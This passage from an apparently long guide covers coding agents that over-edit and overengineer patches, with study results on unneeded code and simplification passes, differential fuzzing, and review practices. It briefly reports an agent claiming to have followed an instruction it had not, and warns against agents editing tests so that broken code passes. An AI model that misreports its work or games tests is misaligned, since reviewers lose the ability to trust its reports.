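These experiments mostly used short programs and older models. In a Hacker News discussion of the over-editing research, *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, Willison wrote that he hadn't seen the problem in Claude Code or Codex "in quite a while".

A larger study partly supports him. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful patches to SWE-bench Verified tasks by 18 recent models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had. But that ratio includes the agents' changes to test files, which made up 60 per cent of their changed lines, and leaves out the developers' tests. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86.

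Goel and colleagues undid one block of adjacent changes at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this measure, 11 per cent of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 per cent in the developers' own patches. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly add features, the figure was between 20 and 22 per cent for both.

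Tests can still pass when useful code is removed, so the researchers had a model write extra checks of the program's behaviour. Undoing an agent's "unneeded" block changed that behaviour in 89 per cent of the cases they checked. Sometimes the block did something that the developer's fix also did, but more often it made a change nobody had requested. After accounting for these checks, the researchers found more unneeded code in the agents' patches than in the developers' (7.5 against 3 per cent). But that comparison favours the developers, because it treats their patch as the standard for correct behaviour. It's therefore unclear from the study who over-edits more, but a reviewer can't assume that an "unneeded" block is harmless.

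The average also varies by model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, while Sonnet left 0.34.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for 28 older systems taken from a public leaderboard in November 2025. In the median system, successful patches changed 122 per cent more lines on average than the developers' patches. Added tests can't explain most of that difference, because the median system edited tests or similar files in only seven of the tasks it solved. Recent agents may be better, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Luo and colleagues averaged the ratios for individual tasks, so a few enormous patches could raise a system's average a great deal.

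Luo and colleagues also found that systems explicitly told to keep patches minimal produced patches about as large as systems without that instruction. This seems to contradict what Zhu and colleagues found when they added the clause, but they changed only the wording, while the 28 systems also differed in their models, tools and procedures. The clause probably does help, but other parts of a system can outweigh its effect.

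Trimming a finished patch can break it. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 shorten the patches from four systems, each of which had solved between 254 and 359 tasks. After the trimming, 29 to 44 of each system's solutions stopped working. Goel and colleagues instead asked models to justify each block of their own patches and drop any they couldn't justify. About two thirds of the dropped code was unneeded, and the cuts broke only 1.8 per cent of the patches. But the models found only about a third of the unneeded code, so a reviewer still has to look for the rest.

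### Reviewing a fix line by line

A reviewer can check a bug fix in four steps:

1. Locate the cause of the bug in the old code.
2. Predict the smallest fix before reading the agent's.
3. Account for every other changed line.
4. Move any clean-up worth keeping into its own change.

Suppose the invented shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a customer who spent exactly £50 had to pay for it. The reviewer finds `order.total > 50` in the function that sets the charge. The smallest fix is to change `>` to `>=`, plus a test with an order of exactly £50. The agent's version, with the reviewer's notes, looks like this:

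```diff
  def delivery_charge(order):
-     if order.total > 50:
-         return 0
-     return 4
+     if order.total is None:                        # needless: every order has a total
+         return 0
+     amount = sum(i.price for i in order.items)     # new behaviour: ignores discounts
+     is_free = amount >= 50                         # contains the fix
+     logger.info("Free delivery: %s", is_free)      # nobody asked for this
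+     return 0 if is_free else 4                     # same result in a different style
```

The new test would pass if its order had no discount. But a customer whose £55 basket costs £45 after a discount would now get free delivery, which is a new bug. The reviewer can find it by asking why the fix needed a new way to calculate the total. The reviewer should send the function back and ask for this instead:

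```diff
-     if order.total > 50:
+     if order.total >= 50:
```

Some extra lines belong in a fix. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new shows that the fix works, and a new function call may need an import. For any other line, the developer who ran the agent should be able to say what would go wrong without it.

If nobody is sure, the reviewer can borrow Goel and colleagues' method, undoing one block and rerunning the tests. This command shows the changes in a file one block at a time and offers to restore the old version of each, where `main` is the branch that the fix will join:

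```
git restore --source=main --patch delivery.py
```

If the tests fail without the block, the fix probably needs it. The block may still matter even if they pass, so the reviewer should find out what it does before deleting it. In the study, 434 of the developers' 1,317 code blocks looked unneeded based on the tests, but most of those 434 did change the program's behaviour.

A fix that only adds lines also deserves a closer look, since it leaves the faulty code in place. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, found that merged fixes had a larger share of deleted lines than rejected ones. In one merged fix, Codex replaced each newly created random-number generator with a shared one. In a rejected fix of similar size, it added caching rules, a new file and a wrapper around existing code. The two fixes came from different projects, and the overall result is only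 a correlation, so deleting more lines won't necessarily get a fix accepted.

### Giving clean-up its own change

Some of an agent's extra edits may be improvements. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion recalled the old advice to "refactor as you go", meaning to tidy the code around whatever you are working on. The commenter wrote that programmers seldom followed this advice, and that people are noticing its drawbacks now that models do.

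A team can follow that advice by putting the delivery fix in one pull request and clearer variable names in another. The reviewer of the fix checks that behaviour changed in one particular way, and the reviewer of the clean-up checks that it stayed the same. If the fix causes trouble, the team can undo it without losing the better names. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research that found reviewers often reject patches for containing irrelevant or mixed changes, not only for their size.

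A second pull request may not be worth the extra time for a few renamed variables. In that case, the agent can put the clean-up in a separate commit in the same pull request, so the reviewer can still read the fix and the clean-up separately. If the clean-up isn't worth a separate commit, the developer should drop it.

### When a wider rewrite is right

Zhu and colleagues limited their study to local repairs, where the rest of the function was correct. But some bugs show that the design is wrong, and then the smallest fix can leave that design in place. Suppose the shop had accepted the design that stores each order's total as both a number and text, and a customer removes an item but the confirmation still shows the old total.

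The smallest fix adds one line to the code that removes items, so that it updates the text too. The same bug will return when someone writes code to apply a refund and forgets to update the text. The better fix is to stop storing the text, so that the two totals can't differ. This fix touches more files, but most of the changed lines are deletions.

A reviewer should consider a wider fix when the same correction is needed in several places, or when that part of the program has failed before. The spreadsheet import that stored order totals as text met both conditions by its second crash, even though each repair was small.

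The wider fix still has to deal with the cause of the bug, and the reviewer should compare it with a sketch, as with any other design. Urgency may decide which fix comes first. If customers are seeing wrong totals today, the shop can merge the one-line fix now and remove the stored text in the next pull request, as long as someone has agreed to do that second change.

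## Instructing the agent to write less and to simplify

Most of the checks described so far happen after the agent has finished. A developer can put several of them into the request instead, for example by naming the function to reuse or the files to leave alone. Once the code is written, an agent can also cut it down before a reviewer reads it. Both methods work much better when the instructions are specific.

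### What to settle before the agent writes

Many harnesses load a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, and OpenAI's Codex reads `AGENTS.md`. According to Anthropic's *Commands* reference for Claude Code, typing `/init` makes the agent write a first version of the file. If the project already has a Codex setup, the command offers to carry it over.

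The most useful lines to add by hand are facts the agent might otherwise get wrong. In the shop, "Every order has a total; the database enforces this" removes the reason to check for a missing total, and "Show money with `format_amount`" makes the agent less likely to write a duplicate of that function.

These files tend to grow. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* recommends moving any part that has become a procedure into a skill, a separate set of instructions that the agent loads only when it uses them. The command `/doctor prompt-audit` looks for outdated instructions and conflicting ones, such as "make everything robust" beside "add no needless checks". Willison's *AI should help us produce better code* describes a company, Every, that ends each project with a review and records what worked so that future agents can use it. A reviewer who has made the same comment on three pull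 requests could add it to the file.

For a large change, the developer can ask for a written plan, using the `/plan` command in Claude Code, and approve it before the agent edits anything. The plan should list every new file, function, database field and package, along with the existing functions the agent intends to call. The reviewer can then ask which requirement would fail without each new item, and strike out unneeded items in seconds. Willison blames some of the most significant technical debt on poor choices during planning, including missing an obvious simple solution. He suggests asking a model for options, though it will offer only solutions that are common in its training data.

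The request should state what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. It can also list functions to reuse. In RepoReuse, a short list of interfaces more than doubled one model's reuse of its own functions.

### Ten techniques compared with simply trying again

A technique that calls a model four times has more chances to produce good code than a single call does, and few studies account for this advantage. Prashank Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, then retested ten techniques with equal numbers of calls.

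One of the ten, best-of-n, is very simple. It asks for several separate programs, discards those that fail the example tests, and keeps the one with the fewest complaints from automatic code checkers. Three others require training, so Kadam ran them only on two versions of Gemma 4. The rest also ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. These are the results for Opus 5.5, where lower is better in both columns:

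| Technique, with four calls | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (one call) | 21.4 | 7.68 |
| Instruction to write good code | 20.0 | 7.53 |
| Plan, then code | 18.7 | 7.32 |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 20.5 | 7.54 |
| Separate reviewer | 17.8 | 7.01 |
| Style guides and examples in the prompt | 17.3 | 7.66 |
| Checkers' complaints sent back to the model | 7.8 | 7.75 |
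| Best of four | 15.3 | 7.26 |

The instruction, the plan and the style guides were each tested by generating four programs and keeping the one that ranked best, as in best-of-four. They still left more issues than the plain prompt did. With one call and no ranking, the general instruction made code 9 to 14 per cent longer, and both the instruction and planning raised the issue count on all four models.

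Sending the checkers' complaints back to the model removed over 60 per cent of the issues on every model, but the gain was mostly limited to what the checkers count. Complexity hardly changed, and a model acting as judge rated the resulting code below best-of-four's on all four models. People who rated a sample of the programs found no reliable difference between any technique and best-of-n.

Kadam then tested nine more models, and best-of-four again left fewer issues than the instruction, the plan, self-criticism, the reviewer or the style guides. Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on one Gemma model. Of these, 51 scored better than a single attempt on everything they were meant to improve. But only one clearly beat best-of-n on its main measure, which could easily be luck with so many comparisons, and 22 were clearly worse.

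Plans may still help against overengineering despite these results. The issues counted were rule violations in mostly short programs, so the count would miss an unnecessary database table. Kadam also ran the techniques on DeepSWE's longer tasks in real repositories, where planning first lowered Opus 5.5's success from 75.2 to 68.2 per cent, a drop slightly larger than the margin of error. But nobody read or corrected those plans, and the main reason to ask for one is so a person can reject a bad design.

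For a small request, a developer can also easily copy best-of-n by running the agent three or four times in separate sessions and starting from the shortest version that passes the tests. If one version is much shorter than the others, it either has a simpler design or is missing something, and comparing them will usually show which.

### A critic that did not write the code

After an agent writes code, the developer can ask for a simpler version in the same session, which is easiest, or in a new one. An agent in a new session may be more likely to question the design because its context doesn't include the reasoning that led to it. In Claude Code, `/clear` starts a conversation with an empty context. The developer can then provide the original request and the diff, without the first agent's explanation, and ask what could be removed.

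Kadam's figures partly support this. Using a separate reviewer led to fewer issues and lower complexity than self-criticism for all four models. Several of the differences are small, though, and the reviewer also had a written list of criteria, which may explain part of the advantage.

Some harnesses now include a simplification pass. Anthropic's `/simplify` runs four review agents in parallel. They look for existing functions to reuse, code to simplify, wasted work, and changes made at the wrong level of abstraction, and the command then applies the fixes. It doesn't look for bugs, which a separate command, `/code-review`, covers. Nous Research, the maker of Hermes Agent, offers a similar pass whose stated core principle is "Four narrow reviewers beat one broad reviewer". That is plausible, but Kadam's retest can't confirm it because it used only one reviewer.

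Opinions of these tools differ. In *Essential Claude Code Skills and Commands* (2026), a programmer calls `/simplify` the skill he uses most often. According to Tessl's *Anthropic open sources its internal code simplifier agent*, early users of that agent asked whether it was worth the extra tokens compared with a well-written prompt. These opinions are not measurements, but a team can run its own test by counting the lines a simplification pass removes from its next ten pull requests.

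A team can also make the simplification pass automatic. Anthropic explains that if a project has its own skill named `simplify`, Claude Code tells the agent to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. The skill's wording matters because the agent will apply it to the same code many times.

### What repeated passes do to code

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly refactors the same code. They took 230 Java files from a collection of standard algorithms, most of them already well written, and sent each to GPT-5.1 with the request "Refactor this code for improved readability." They then sent each result back with the same request, for five passes in all. The model had no memory of earlier passes.

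| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines left unchanged | 45% | 76% | 86% | 89% | 92% |

The model rewrote more than half the lines of good code on the first pass, then gradually made fewer changes. By the end, the average file did the same work as before but had grown by over a quarter, from just under 60 lines of code to about 73. Comments at the ends of lines or inside functions had almost disappeared. The code grew mainly because the model split it into smaller methods (functions inside a class), raising the average from 3.1 per file to about 6. Some of the splits may have made the code easier to read, but Peitek and colleagues didn't test that.

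They also gave the model copies of the files without comments or with meaningless names. These ended up about the same size as the others, so the model seems to pull code towards a style of its own. When the request emphasised naming, the model barely changed the structure, but it never stopped renaming things. In later passes it was still changing names on about a fifth of the lines, and it sometimes went back to names it had dropped. The researchers recommend setting a rule for when to stop.

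If a `simplify` skill runs before every commit and its instructions are to make the code "cleaner", the agent can always find something to change, and the reviewer has to read each change. Restricting the skill to deletions limits this, because the agent will eventually have nothing left to delete.

### Whether the simplified code still does the same thing

When a model removes code, it can also remove behaviour. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify Python code or make it faster. For simplification, they told the models to remove redundancy and make the code more concise, or to return the original if they couldn't simplify it safely.

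The researchers compared each rewrite with its original using differential fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs, runs both versions on each, and reports any difference in output. They tested single functions on 2,000 inputs and whole programs on 1,000, and counted even one mismatch as a change in behaviour. After dropping rewrites that didn't compile or took too long, they had 3,538 left.

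Between 19 and 35 per cent of the rewrites changed what the code did, depending on the model. Rewrites meant to simplify the code were about as likely to change its behaviour as those meant to speed it up. GPT-4o was the most reliable model overall, but its simplifications changed the behaviour of 8.5 per cent of the functions in one set, 15.7 per cent in another, and 20.2 per cent of the whole programs.

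The existing tests missed about a fifth of these changes. Out of every 100 rewrites, roughly 26 changed behaviour, and about six of those passed every test. Having more tests didn't help much. The set with 21 tests per problem missed 22.4 per cent of the changed programs, while the set with three missed 21.7 per cent. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests check the same paths through the code.

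The models in this study are old, and each gave one answer without running anything. A current agent would run the tests and repair what failed, so its error rate should be lower, but it wouldn't notice changes that the tests miss. In Peitek and colleagues' experiment, the pass rate on existing tests fell by a reassuringly small amount, less than one per cent with each round, but tests can't reveal the kind of change that only the fuzzer caught. The failures the tests did find were typically in edge cases such as empty input, which a thin set of tests is likely to leave out.

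Open-ended requests can also weaken security. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly "improved" ten secure programs, and critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 per cent after five rounds. In another study it cites, requiring each revision to pass an automatic scanner raised the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent, because the scanner's rules didn't detect when the model removed a defence.

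### Do models simplify well once someone tells them how?

Karpathy and Chen both reported that agents simplified code quickly once someone described a better approach. The best controlled evidence comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues' deletion benchmark, where giving the models the exact lines to remove helped Claude Opus 4.8 a lot and GPT-5.6 Sol less. In all these cases, a person had already done the hard part of working out what to remove.

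Agents are less reliable with general preferences and long lists. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes RACE, a benchmark that adds requirements such as naming or length to coding tasks. With five requirements at once, almost no model could meet them all and still write correct code. On CIFE, a set of 1,000 tasks with 13 kinds of constraint, models followed every constraint in 39 to 66 per cent of cases. These results are a good reason to keep an instruction file short. Even a short file may not be enough, since Karpathy's few standing instructions didn't stop the faults he complained about.

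An agent may also report that it has followed an instruction when it hasn't, as Chen found with the regular expressions. A text search is a faster way to check than asking the agent again.

Reducing one kind of excess can also introduce another. Chapados and colleagues' agents lowered their complexity scores partly by splitting functions, and GPT-5.1 doubled the number of methods when asked for readability. The anti-slop prompt also did little to slow the growth of excess code. So the claim holds when someone names a particular simplification, but there is much less evidence that an agent will keep preferring simple code because of an instruction in a file.

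### Simplifying without breaking anything

A reviewer or developer can run a simplification in five steps:

1. Write tests for the behaviour that has to stay, and commit the current version.
2. Name the simpler design.
3. Ask for deletions, not improvements.
4. Compare the size and behaviour of the two versions.
5. Stop when a pass only moves code around.

The tests should use the program as its users do, because a test of an internal function will fail as soon as the agent deletes that function. For the shop's payment reminders, a test would create an invoice, move the date forward by 14 days, run the nightly job and count the emails. Another would pay the invoice first and check that no email was sent.

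In that example, the agent's 400-line version kept a table of scheduled reminders, while the reviewer's sketch calculated them from dates. The request could be:

```
Replace the table of scheduled reminders with one nightly job that finds overdue
invoices from sent_on, paid_on and a new field, reminded_on.
Delete all code and tests that only the table needed.
Call the existing format_amount and send_email. Add no classes, settings or packages.
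Change only files that this pull request already changes.
Do not edit test_reminder_emails.py.
If a part has to stay, keep it and tell me which requirement needs it.
```

| Clause | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Replace the table | It names the design, so the agent doesn't polish the old one |
| Delete all code and tests | Otherwise the agent may bypass the old code and leave it in place |
| Call the existing functions | It prevents new clones |
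| Add no classes, settings or packages | It stops one excess from replacing another |
| Change only these files | It keeps unrelated clean-up out of the diff |
| Do not edit the test file | The agent can't make a broken version pass by changing the tests |
| If a part has to stay | It gives the agent an alternative to deleting something important |

The last clause also gives the reviewer something to check. If the agent keeps a few lines and explains that they prevent a second email after a crash, the reviewer can ask the shop's owner whether that matters.

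To compare sizes, `git diff --shortstat main` prints the number of lines that the whole change adds and removes. Running it before and after the pass shows whether the pull request really shrank. To compare behaviour, the developer can borrow Dristi and Dwyer's method for any function that takes simple inputs. Suppose the agent has replaced the hand-written loop in `add_commas` with a call to `format_amount`. With both versions at hand, this runs them on 2,000 random numbers:

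```python
for _ in range(2000):
    n = random.randint(-1_000_000, 1_000_000)
    assert add_commas(n) == format_amount(n), n
```

It soon stops at a number such as -482913. The old loop misplaces a comma there, as it did with -500, so this mismatch is a reason to accept the change.

A developer can judge whether another pass is worthwhile by what the last one removed. If it removed a branch, a stored value or a whole function that its callers no longer need, another pass may find more to remove. If it replaced 40 lines with 38 that make the same decisions in differently named functions, the developer should restore the version from before that pass and send it for review.

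## Organising review when agents write faster than people read

All the checks described so far take a reviewer's time, and agents have greatly increased the amount of code to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit their use.

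### How long a day's code takes to read

In early 2025, the average active developer at this company changed 5,246 lines a month, over 14.1 active days. By April 2026 the figures were 12,505 lines and 15.2 days. Reading speed depends on the code and the reader, so suppose for illustration that a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, or one line every 12 seconds:

| One developer's output | Lines a day | Time to read them |
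|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 372 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| April 2026 | 823 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| April 2026, with diffs a third smaller | 549 | 1 hour 50 minutes |

Making diffs a third smaller cuts reading time by a third at any reading speed. Here, that saves reviewers 55 minutes a day for each developer whose code they read. They would still spend almost 50 per cent more time reading than in early 2025, and diffs would have to shrink by 55 per cent to return to that level. Deleting needless checks probably won't save that much, so a team also needs simpler designs and fewer unnecessary changes. These times are rough estimates because the line counts include tests, deleted lines and some generated files that nobody reads closely.

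GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* proposes a ten-minute schedule for reviewing an agent's pull request. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company had 61 lines in April 2026, so ten minutes would allow about ten seconds a line. A few very large pull requests raised the average to about 288 lines, at which ten minutes would allow only about two seconds a line. A fixed time slot therefore suits most pull requests but not the large ones, where an unnecessary design can take up hundreds of lines.

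### What happened to human review

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
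|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People now comment on more pull requests than before, although on a smaller share of the total. For every 100 pull requests the company used to have, 39 received a written comment and 61 did not. It now has 310, of which about 65 receive one and 245 do not, so the number without any human comment has roughly quadrupled. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read every line, but hasn't asked the author to remove any.

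Correctness didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. After He and colleagues adjusted for how busy each author was, authors were no more likely than usual to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix in the two weeks after it merged. That is reassuring about serious bugs but is weak evidence about overengineering, because developers seldom undo code that works. Meanwhile, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, while the number of files in each barely changed. He and colleagues think more verbose code may be part of the reason, but they couldn't measure how much of it was useful.

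The company relied on automated review because pull requests that people commented on were taking longer to merge. Before the increase, one in ten merged pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. Company-wide delays shortened mainly because more pull requests merged without a written human comment.

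The data come from one company with unusually generous budgets, where developers chose when to start using AI. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of the tools. They can't say how much of the remaining rise came from AI, but reviewers face the pressure whatever the cause.

Human review has held up better in some other places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source AI repositories. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and this rate stayed steady throughout. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators",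 the contributors who used agents most heavily, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the agents arrived, to below 30 per cent. These people therefore already worked with less review than others before they had agents.

### How much of the extra code ships

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared what the two did next. Autocomplete and agents together raised the number of commits by 180 per cent but the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, by only 30 per cent. For agents that work alongside a developer, the increase gets smaller at almost every stage:

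| Measure of output | Increase after 21–30 weeks |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks at stages that still depend on people, such as review. They also discuss the possibility that agents' coding style inflates the early measures, for example through verbose code. Both explanations could be true. By a rough calculation, the average commit became about four times as long, and verbose code, larger tasks and generated files could all have contributed. But verbose code doesn't directly explain why commits rose so much more than releases, since writing a function in 40 lines instead of ten doesn't create extra commits. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because one release may now contain more features than it used to.

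*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more direct evidence about review. It compares 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its developers added 30 per cent more lines and opened 23 per cent more pull requests, but the number of tasks finished in its issue tracker didn't rise detectably. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase in finished tasks of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. He and colleagues also found longer reviews and slightly more comments on AI-labelled pull requests, but no extra rounds of revision, so it is less clear how much rework agents cause.

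In a GitLab survey reported by IT Brew, 85 per cent of 1,528 people who work on software delivery and security said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab sells software for those later stages, but its survey is consistent with the measurements. If reviewers' time limits what a team can ship, 200 unnecessary lines in one pull request also delay the pull requests behind it.

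### What maintainers refuse

If excess code were a common reason for refusing agents' work, team rules could concentrate on it. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests from open-source projects. They took 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. These are the results most relevant to overengineering:

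| Reason for rejection | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| The project chose another solution | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Poor design | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Too large | 1.5% | 0% |
| No added value | 1.1% | 0% |
| More complex than the problem warranted | 0.2% | 0% |

The last four rows account for 20 of the 545 rejected pull requests by agents (3.7 per cent) and six of the 109 by people (5.5 per cent). Maintainers therefore seldom named excess or poor design as their main reason, and did so no more often for agents than for people. But over two thirds of the agents' rejected pull requests had no stated reason, and a maintainer faced with 2,000 lines may reject them without explaining why. The sample also excludes pull requests that were trimmed during review and then merged.

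Some individual cases do fit the complaint. All eight pull requests refused for their size came from agents, seven of them from Claude Code. One contributor apologised for the size and promised to send several smaller pull requests instead. Another project's owner created a "SLOP" label to shame contributors of low-value generated code. The data come from the first seven months of 2025, so newer agents may get different responses.

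Other studies confirm that a rejection is weak evidence about the quality of the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes only 35.7 per cent of 353 rejections to the agent and 31.2 per cent to the project's workflow. The rest had no visible explanation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a technically correct change that maintainers closed because it didn't address the real performance problem. In another case, reviewers cited the project's policy document when they rejected large-scale changes.

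METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three established Python projects review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. When they requested changes, they had to say whether the main function failed, other code broke, or the code quality was too low. Requiring a reason avoids the problem of silent rejections and better shows what reviewers object to, although "code quality" covers much more than excess code. A team could add "larger than the task needs" to its standard reasons for requesting changes and count how often reviewers choose it.

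### Rules that put the work on the author

Team rules can move some of the work from the reviewer to the developer who ran the agent. That developer knows what the request was and can throw the code away before anyone else spends time on it.

In *When I reject AI code even if it works*, Brasil (2026) says he rejects code if he can't explain the approach in his own words, if the diff is bigger than the problem, if the code introduces abstractions before anyone has shown a need for them, if it makes the system harder to reason about, or if he is trusting the output more than his own understanding. More often than not, he rejects everything from the first session and starts again. He says the second attempt goes better because by then he understands the problem and can steer the agent.

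Brasil says that big tasks still take him days with this method, and his account is one programmer's experience, without measurements. But his rules suit teams with too little review capacity, because they use the author's time before a colleague's. "Bigger than the problem" is the most useful of the five rules for keeping code minimal, but it is also the vaguest, so applying it requires a sketch or an expected size to compare the code with.

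A short description can show the reviewer whether the author has done this work. For the invented shop's payment reminders, it might say:

```
Purpose:  email each customer once if an invoice is unpaid after 14 days
Design:   a nightly job finds overdue invoices from dates we already store
Reused:   format_amount, send_email
New:      the field reminded_on, so that nobody gets two reminders
Left out: text messages, repeated attempts on the same night
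Unsure:   what happens if the job crashes just after sending an email
```

The author should write this, or at least be able to defend it without asking the agent, because a model can confidently describe any design, including one that nobody needs.

In its guide, GitHub also advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request if the change touches more than five unrelated files, if nobody can state its purpose in one sentence, if it comes with no plan or an empty description, or if the automatic checks are failing and only test files have changed. The first three conditions can catch a change that mixes unrelated work or lacks an explanation, even when it is short enough to pass a line limit. According to GitHub, large pull requests without a structured plan are much more likely to end with an agent that stops responding or misses the point of the review, but it gives no figures.

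The problem also affects experienced teams. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, describes spending days on a feature and a dashboard rewrite that ended up in one enormous pull request. Her team found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

GitHub's ten-minute review schedule starts with classifying the change and checking whether it weakens the automatic tests. The reviewer then spends about two minutes searching for existing versions of any new helper functions, three minutes tracing the most important path through the code, and the rest on security and evidence from tests. GitHub calls the search for duplicates the most worthwhile thing a reviewer can do, and wants the author to remove any duplicate before the merge because agents will otherwise copy it again. That prediction is plausible, given how much copying SlopCodeBench found as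 programs grew.

The schedule has no step for asking whether a simpler design exists. A reviewer who follows it exactly could remove a duplicated helper, trace a path through the table of scheduled reminders, find no errors and approve all 400 lines. For any change that adds a table, package or layer, the team should check the design before the ten minutes begin.

### Tools, agents and people

Some checks need no human judgment, and a person should never spend time on them. Others can start with an agent's suggestions. This division of the work follows from what each is good at:

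| Who checks | What to check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tools | Copied code, unused code, untested lines, growing functions | Code that does the same job in different words |
| Review agents | Possible duplicates, parts without a requirement, obvious mistakes | Facts about the business that nobody wrote down |
| People | Whether the change is needed, its design, who will maintain it | Anything they have no time to read |

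Tools are especially useful for spotting trends, because a reviewer who sees one diff at a time can miss slow growth, such as that of the main function in SlopCodeBench's forge problem. A tool could note on each pull request how much its largest function has grown over the last ten changes. Reporting the trend is better than blocking changes above a fixed limit, because the agents that Chapados and colleagues studied met a complexity limit partly by splitting functions.

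A review agent should look at the code next, after any simplification pass the author wants to run. GitHub's guide recommends that Copilot review the code first and that the author deal with its findings before a person starts. GitHub sells Copilot, but the order makes sense because human reviewers have the least time and shouldn't spend it on obvious mistakes. Andrea Griffiths, who wrote the guide, also automated her own checklist so that it blocks a merge if it finds a critical problem.

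A first pass can also make the code longer. According to the guide, Copilot flags missing error handling, and an author who accepts every such comment may add the same needless checks that a human reviewer would later remove. The team can reduce this risk with an instruction to the review agent:

```
Ask for a new check only if you can name an input that reaches this line and fails.
For each new class, setting, layer or package, name the requirement that needs it.
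List existing functions that do the same job, with file and line number.
```

The author should then be free to decline a suggestion with a reason, so the agent's comments don't become requirements of their own.

GitHub says automated review should be a prerequisite for human review, not a replacement. A busy team can easily let automated review replace human review, as happened at He and colleagues' company, where the share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read.

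It's more sensible to require human review for anything that later code will depend on, such as a database table, a setting, a public interface or a new package, than for changes above a certain size. A two-line diff can add a package that the team will have to update for years, while a 300-line correction to the help pages may need only a quick look. Text changes and routine updates with good tests can go through with automated review alone, perhaps with a person reading a random sample.

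The person who approves a design also needs to know who will maintain it. If the nightly reminder job fails in six months, somebody has to know why it exists and which parts are safe to change. The developer who ran the agent should be responsible for this by default. Tidy formatting shouldn't reassure reviewers, even though Huang and colleagues found that comments on agents' code were milder in tone.

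### Dense code and artificial splitting

The usual objection to a line limit is that people will meet it without making the code simpler. One way is to squeeze the same work into fewer lines:

```python
# four lines
if invoice.paid_on:
    continue
send_reminder(invoice)
invoice.reminded_on = today

# one line, same result
invoice.paid_on or (send_reminder(invoice), setattr(invoice, "reminded_on", today))
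```

The second version makes the same decision and takes longer to understand. A formatter can break up long lines, but it won't turn this expression back into plain steps, so the reviewer has to reject it for being hard to read. The team should say openly that a longer, clearer version is always acceptable.

Splitting a change into smaller pull requests can do more damage. Suppose a team limits pull requests to 150 lines, and a developer splits the 400-line reminder system into four of 100 lines each. The first adds the table of scheduled reminders, the second keeps it up to date, the third sends the emails and the fourth adds tests. The reviewer of the first sees only a small, sensible table, which has already been merged by the time the email code is ready for review. Nobody has compared the whole design with a nightly job that needs no table, and the team has still had to read all 400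 lines.

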